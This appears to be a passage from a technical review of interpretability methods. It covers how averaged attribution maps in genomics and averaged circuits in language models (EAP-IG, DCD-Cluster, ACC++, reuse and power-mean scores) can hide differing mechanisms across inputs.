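SEAM can also work without a network. Seitz and colleagues applied it to measurements of how strongly the protein ZFP187 binds to every possible eight-letter sequence. They built each map from the measured effects of changing single letters. The cluster averages recovered both of the protein's known binding patterns, along with weaker ones that standard analysis often misses. This is good evidence that clustering and averaging can find real patterns in measured data, but it does not test the averaged maps of the neural networks.

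Laboratory data can also cast doubt on an average. In mouse stem cells, TF-MoDISco found a motif for the factor Oct4, but *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* excludes it from further analysis. The motif did not appear reliably when the researchers trained the network on different parts of the data. It matched only 132 places in the genome, and a binding experiment showed little sign of Oct4 there.

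Most checks are weaker than this. Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the network-derived motifs in JASPAR by matching them to existing frequency matrices. A match makes a motif more credible, but it doesn't show how many individual sites the motif describes well. The procedure would also reject a correct motif that no earlier experiment had found.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Position* that poor validation is common throughout the field. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that interpret machine-learning models in genomics, and its answers matched a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. Of the 3,575 papers, 86% used only one interpretation method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and only 2.8% included laboratory experiments to test the interpretations. Most reported one to three successes and no failures.

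Zhou and colleagues also tested five attribution methods on three networks that predict the binding of five transcription factors. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. The two methods that agreed most shared about 13 of their 20 highest-scoring positions. On the network they describe in most detail, the highest-scoring stretch typically covered more than half of the known binding site for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif. It usually missed the site completely for SP1 and TBP, whose sites lie in DNA dominated by certain letters.

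In deletion tests for SP1 and TBP on the same network, masking letters barely lowered the prediction, whichever method was used to choose them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably found what the network used. But masked sequences are unlike real DNA, which is the usual weakness of deletion tests.

These results concern single maps, and Zhou and colleagues did not test TF-MoDISco or SEAM. Averaging could reduce random errors in the maps, but not a method's tendency to highlight the general mix of letters in every sequence. According to *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), another source of error is that gradients measure changes towards fractional letters, which real DNA cannot have. SEAM reduces this error by subtracting the mean of the four letters' scores at each position.

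Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three attribution methods, comparing deletion tests with random masking, and reporting results for every sequence instead of a few good examples. The last recommendation matters especially for averaged motifs, because they can look clear even when most of the individual maps are wrong. Suppose 1,000 sequences contain a binding site, and a method finds it in 200 of them but scatters its scores over unrelated letters in the other 800. The 200 good segments form a cluster with a clean average, while the scattered ones match no cluster and are left out. Dividing the number of segments averaged into the motif by the number of sequences known to contain the site would show that the average describes only a fifth of them.

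## Language-model circuits averaged over many prompts

The attributions discussed so far mostly score parts of an input, such as pixels or DNA letters. Researchers who study how language models work often score the connections between a model's internal parts instead. They average these scores over hundreds of prompts for one task, such as addition, and keep the connections with the highest averages. They call these connections a circuit and interpret it as the way the model performs the task. But the model may handle some prompts differently from others, and the usual test of a circuit does not reveal this.

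### Circuits, edges and ablation

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Its layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Each of these components adds its output to a running total that all later components read. An edge is the direct path from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and models with seven or eight billion parameters have about a million. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour.

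Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing the signals there with uninformative ones. These can be zeros, averages or the signals from a counterfactual prompt, which lacks the clue to the right answer. For example, a model should complete "After Anna and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to" with "Anna". If Carla passes the salt in the counterfactual prompt, there is no reason to prefer Anna over Ben as the answer.

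Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full model $G$ with a faithfulness score:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, measured as the difference between their raw scores, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it is negative if the circuit prefers it less strongly than the fully ablated model does. It measures fidelity to the model much as the insertion test does for images, with edges in place of pixels.

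### How averaging produces a circuit

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Score every edge $e$ on every prompt $x_i$. The score $s(e;x_i)$ estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer depends on that edge.
2. Average each edge's scores over the $n$ prompts:

$$\bar s(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(e;x_i)$$

3. Keep the edges with the highest averages. Researchers usually take the smallest such set that reaches a target, often a faithfulness of at least 0.8 on new prompts.

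The most direct way to score an edge is to ablate it and rerun the model, but this takes one run per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the edge's signal by a gradient. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients with the counterfactual prompt as the baseline.

The procedure is explain-then-average followed by a cut-off. Suppose half the prompts ask the model for a sum, the other half ask it to look up what is in a box, and only four edges score above zero on any prompt.

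| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Boxes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A circuit of four edges contains all of them, although no prompt uses more than two, so it describes no member of the group, just like the mean attribution of the four flats. A circuit of two edges contains only the edges for sums, because their scores are larger, and omits the other mechanism.

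### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately produced such a mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using two tasks, addition and entity binding (remembering which object is in which box). They found one circuit from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 entity-binding prompts and one from 300 of each. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG score. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts for each task.

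| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit are each nearly useless on the other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed circuit matches the addition circuit on addition and beats the entity-binding circuit on entity binding, so its scores alone give no reason to suspect that it came from two tasks.

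The edges of the mixed circuit do show the mixture. Of these, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. So the averaging did not uncover a third mechanism that serves both tasks.

All three circuits have the same number of edges, so these figures also imply that the mixed circuit contains 83% of the entity-binding circuit but only 43% of the addition circuit. The mixed circuit does just as well on addition without the other 57%, so those edges must be unnecessary or replaceable. The imbalance may be because edge scores are larger on entity-binding prompts, as in the example above. Rescaling each prompt's scores before averaging would test this.

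Rai and colleagues found the effect with EAP-IG in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. When the separate circuits were tested on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. On GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues also scored edges by direct ablation and found the same pattern.

With plain EAP, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one exception, the two separate circuits already worked fairly well on each other's task. The other exception was addition and entity binding on Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The mixed circuit contained 73% of the entity-binding circuit's edges, so a large overlap between two circuits does not guarantee similar behaviour. Averaging can combine two mechanisms or lose one of them, depending on how the researchers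 score the edges.

The averaged circuit also depends on the share of prompts that comes from each task. On GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts for sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) with prompts for indirect object identification (the task in the example about Anna and Ben). A circuit from sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on the second task. When the second task supplied 30% of the prompts, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit dedicated to that task, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit. An averaged circuit may therefore miss part or all of a mechanism that the model uses on only a small share of prompts.

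### Why high faithfulness does not show a single mechanism

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is sufficient for a set of prompts, but not that each prompt uses all of it. Edges that matter only for entity binding barely affect arithmetic prompts, so including them in the circuit barely changes its score on those prompts. The full model scores exactly 1 on every task. Limiting the circuit to 5% of the edges makes the test stricter, but 5% of a million edges is 50,000, which could contain several mechanisms.

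A more informative test would remove from the mixed circuit the edges found only in the entity-binding circuit. If faithfulness then fell sharply on entity binding but stayed high on addition, the circuit would contain at least two separable parts. However, this test requires knowing how to divide the prompts. A mix of two tasks can easily be divided by task, but a dataset for one task comes with no such division.

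### Variants of one task

To see whether prompts for a single task share a mechanism, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Each pair of variants they compared differed in one respect, such as the wording, the number of people or the use of letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from the other variant in the pair. With $C_i$ for the circuit from variant $i$ and $D_i$ for its test prompts, transfer from $i$ to $j$ fails if

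$$f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)>\max(\epsilon_i,\epsilon_j)$$

The left-hand side is how far the borrowed circuit falls short of the variant's own circuit. The noise floor $\epsilon$, estimated by resampling, is the difference that could arise from the choice of test prompts alone. Its median was 0.056.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
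| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer both ways, so a circuit from one wording of a task often fails to explain another. However, 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The failures vary greatly in size. No circuit applied to another wording falls short by more than about 0.03, but the noise floors are so low that two of the five pairs still count as one-way.

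One-way transfer is hard to interpret. In one set of variants, the prompt lists eight objects in boxes, and only the object asked about changes. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth object's own circuit. The circuit for the eighth object scores 1.22 on questions about the first, compared with 0.80 for the first object's own circuit. The mechanism for the eighth object may include the one for the first, a possibility Rai and colleagues raise for such pairs, or the circuit for the first object may be a poor one.

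The seven pairs that fail both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three, one on each of the three models, compare names with letters (as in "Person X") in indirect object identification. A fourth compares prompts about three people with prompts that contain a distracting sentence. The other three involve questions about the eighth object. The shortfalls in these pairs range from 0.059 to 0.54, and the smallest only just exceeds its noise floor of 0.053.

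The noise floor may also be too low, because it accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an index of only 0.58. The seven pairs had indices between 0.30 and 0.48, so their circuits differ more than chance variation in the prompts would suggest. Finding each variant's circuit several times from different prompts would show how much of the shortfall comes from that variation.

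### Clustering the prompts before averaging

The remedy Rai and colleagues propose is to divide the prompts into groups before averaging anything. Their method, DCD-Cluster, does this without knowing which task or variant a prompt belongs to:

1. Compute the EAP-IG score of every edge on each prompt.
2. Replace the scores with ones and zeros. The ones mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the prompt's total absolute score.
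3. Reduce each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with PCA.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means.
5. Average the edge scores within each cluster and keep the top edges, which gives one circuit per cluster.

In the second step, a prompt with the scores 90, 9, 0.6 and 0.4 becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). This stops prompts with large scores from dominating the clustering. But a prompt with the scores 9, −90, 0.6 and 0.4 also becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), so the method ignores the direction of each kept edge's effect and its size relative to the others. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step.

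When given a mixture of prompts from different tasks, the method produced clusters that each contained prompts from only one task, on all three models. On GPT-2 Small, it returned three clusters of sequence completion and four of indirect object identification. The clusters' circuits were faithful mainly to prompts from their own task, whereas circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked about equally well on both. But these tasks are easy to separate, because a list of repeated names looks nothing like a sentence about a shop. Clustering the prompts by their words might have worked too.

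The harder test mixes variants of one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, all the prompts for indirect object identification and 87% to 99% of those for entity binding fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits formed two clear blocks, one faithful to each variant. A fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven pairs, so clustering did better, but the comparison includes very few cases.

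For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. Some of the disagreement with the transfer test may come from flaws in that test. On Qwen2.5, DCD-Cluster put equal numbers of entity-binding prompts with commas and with full stops into the same clusters. The full-stop circuit had scored 0.53 on comma prompts, compared with 1.10 for the comma circuit. But it scored only 0.45 on full-stop prompts, so it may have transferred badly because it was a poor circuit, not because the two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms.

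The results also depend on knowing how many clusters to use. For mixtures of different tasks, Rai and colleagues chose the number with the gap statistic, which compares the tightness of the clusters with that expected in random data. For mixtures of two or three variants, the gap statistic typically gave ten clusters, so they instead used the number of variants, which a researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not know. The random groups had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fair, but it does not show how well the method would work in practice.

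If the edge scores miss what the model uses, clustering would group prompts by the attribution method's errors. The EAP-IG circuits all had a faithfulness above 0.3 on their own variant's prompts, with a median of 0.90. With plain EAP, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3, and one scored −0.85.

Two reasonable methods can lead to different groups. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal from LRP. On the same prompt, the two methods' scores for the model's components had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. The choice of method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

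### One circuit for each prompt

Another option is to find a circuit for each prompt and never average them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this with a method called ACC++. It asks why each attention head links one word to another:

1. It splits the information that reaches the head into signals, each from one earlier component in one direction of the model's internal space.
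2. It ranks the signals with integrated gradients and removes them in order until the head no longer makes the link.
3. It repeats the process for the attention heads that sent the removed signals.

ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, its average circuit had 85 components and 154 edges, compared with 205 components and 639 edges for its predecessor. In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 215 edges instead of 7,086. The removal test shows that the signals affect where the heads attend, but not that they determine the answer. Franco and colleagues found that removing some of the signals often affected the answer too. ACC++ does not trace what led an MLP block to produce a signal, so part of each circuit is missing.

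Franco and colleagues then clustered the circuits by the Jaccard distance between them. The prompts used 15 wordings and two name orders. The person who receives the object is named first in half the prompts, as Anna is in the earlier example, and second in the other half. GPT-2 Small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each order, and wording made no clear difference. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many small clusters that followed the wording. The clustering did not use the labels for name order or wording, so the match is good evidence that the groups did not arise by chance.

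They summarize each cluster with its medoid. In GPT-2 Small, both medoids contain the attention head that copies the right name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. When the recipient comes second, the circuit marks that name as the "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the circuit relies on more general cues about the structure of the sentence. A list of the components common to both circuits would include this head without showing that it works differently in each.

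Rai and colleagues' results on GPT-2 Small partly support this division. Their circuit for prompts with the recipient first scored only 0.52 on prompts with the recipient second, where the circuit made for those prompts scored 0.85. On prompts with the recipient first, the recipient-second circuit scored 0.55 and the recipient-first circuit 0.59, a difference too small to count as a failure. On Qwen2.5 and Llama, their clustering put both name orders in one group, so the number of groups needed for a task can differ between models.

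Prompts in different languages also used shared components but different signals. Franco and colleagues traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their syntactic distance (0.83) and genealogical distance (0.88). These correlations come from only six language pairs, and the researchers call them suggestive. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

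### How much of each prompt's circuit recurs

Li and Subramani measured directly how well one circuit represents its members. They studied six tasks on five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. Instead of averaging scores, they let the prompts vote: the task's circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits $C_i$. They call the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers its reuse:

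$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

This measures how faithful the averaged circuit is to the individual prompts in the group. The result depended almost entirely on whether the units were whole components or individual neurons inside MLP blocks. The table gives the results with EAP-IG.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
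| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

In a model with 300,000 neurons, each prompt's circuit contains 30,000, and a reuse of 3.9% means that only about 1,200 of those are also in the task's circuit. The rest vary too much from prompt to prompt to appear in a majority of the prompts' circuits. With relevance patching, reuse was 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons.

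The reuse figure for components is high partly because there are few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a prompt's circuit contains 23 components. Any two circuits of 23 MLP blocks must share at least 20 of them, whatever the prompts are. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the tasks' circuits, so high reuse was almost inevitable.

The specificity gap is the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. With a gap of 0.7 points, removing the addition circuit, for example, typically hurts addition only slightly more than removing the circuit for multiple-choice science questions does. The component circuits recur because they contain parts required for almost everything the model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of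 them MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For five of the six tasks, this harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Addition was a partial exception, with the model losing 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The neuron circuits show that a summary can have low fidelity to its members and still identify parts that affect the model's accuracy. They covered only about 4% of each prompt's circuit, but ablating them lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than ablating the same number of random neurons. There were exceptions, such as indirect object identification, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

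These results fit those of Rai and colleagues and of Franco and colleagues better than they first appear to. Two prompts can use the same components but connect them with different edges, or send different signals along the same edges. Prompts therefore look more alike when the units of analysis are larger, and anyone who claims that a model always solves a task the same way needs to specify the units.

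### A shared core with different edges around it

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which might explain why they recur so rarely. Sparse features, like those Xie and Al-Moubayed extracted from GPT-2 Small, are meant to separate those things. But in Li and Subramani's tests on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse features were only slightly more consistent than circuits of neurons and about as specific to their tasks.

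Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, report a more encouraging result for a different target, the score of a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept such as toxicity from a model's internal activity. For each prompt, they traced which sparse features raised the probe's score and called the result a concept-attribution graph. The graphs shared a core of features, though their outer parts differed from prompt to prompt. Across 100 prompts, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

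The core may still not cover most of any one graph. If a random feature appears in 1% of the graphs, a feature that appears 21 times as often is missing from 79% of them. The selection also favours recurring features, because a feature that appears in only one or two prompts cannot predict the score across many. A measure like Li and Subramani's reuse would show how much of each prompt's graph the core explains.

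The recurring features may also have little to do with the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the type of text rather than the sentiment. Another feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and in none of those that required only recall. It responds to comparisons between two options, such as "formal or casual", so it may identify the questions' format more than the reasoning needed to answer them.

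### Recurring or occasionally strong features

Voting favours units that recur, while an ordinary mean can also favour a unit that is very strong on a few prompts. A power mean makes this choice explicit. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, provide one in a tool for finding the features behind a fact. Circuit-Diff edits a single fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and scores each sparse feature by how much its role changes. To avoid relying on one phrasing, the tool can repeat this for $m$ phrasings of the same fact. If feature $i$ has the score $\Phi_i(p)$ on phrasing $p$, its combined score is

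$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With $\rho = 1$, this is the ordinary mean. The tool offers $\rho = 1/2$, labeled "breadth", and $\rho = 2$, labeled "peak". Suppose one feature has the same score on all four phrasings of a fact, and another has a high score on only one.

| Scores on four phrasings | Breadth | Ordinary mean | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
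| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 6 |

Breadth ranks the steady feature far above the occasional one, and peak reverses the order. In general, a feature that scores $s$ on a share $q$ of the phrasings and zero on the rest has a combined score of $s\,q^{1/\rho}$. A feature that appears on a quarter of the phrasings keeps a sixteenth of its score under breadth, a quarter under the ordinary mean and half under peak. Peak is better for finding a mechanism that the model uses on only some phrasings, but it gives more weight to a single noisy score.

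The tool divides each phrasing's scores by their median before combining them, so that phrasings with larger scores do not dominate. It also discards any feature that becomes more active on some phrasings and less active on others. This prevents opposite changes from being mistaken for agreement, but it also removes features whose role depends on the phrasing, which a search for several mechanisms would need.

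Friedman and Song release this part of the tool without evaluating it. They tested the scores only on single prompts, by taking the features that appeared after an edit and activating the top 5% of them in the unedited model. Over 24 edits, this raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence on the answer. Both sets of features suppressed the old answer about equally well.

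The single-prompt results also show a risk in rewarding features that recur. One feature ranked near the top in 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated. Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the editing method rather than any of the facts. Such a feature would probably also recur across phrasings of the same fact, so ranking by breadth would place it high. Their software therefore also counts how many edits each feature appears in, so users can discount features that appear regardless of the fact.
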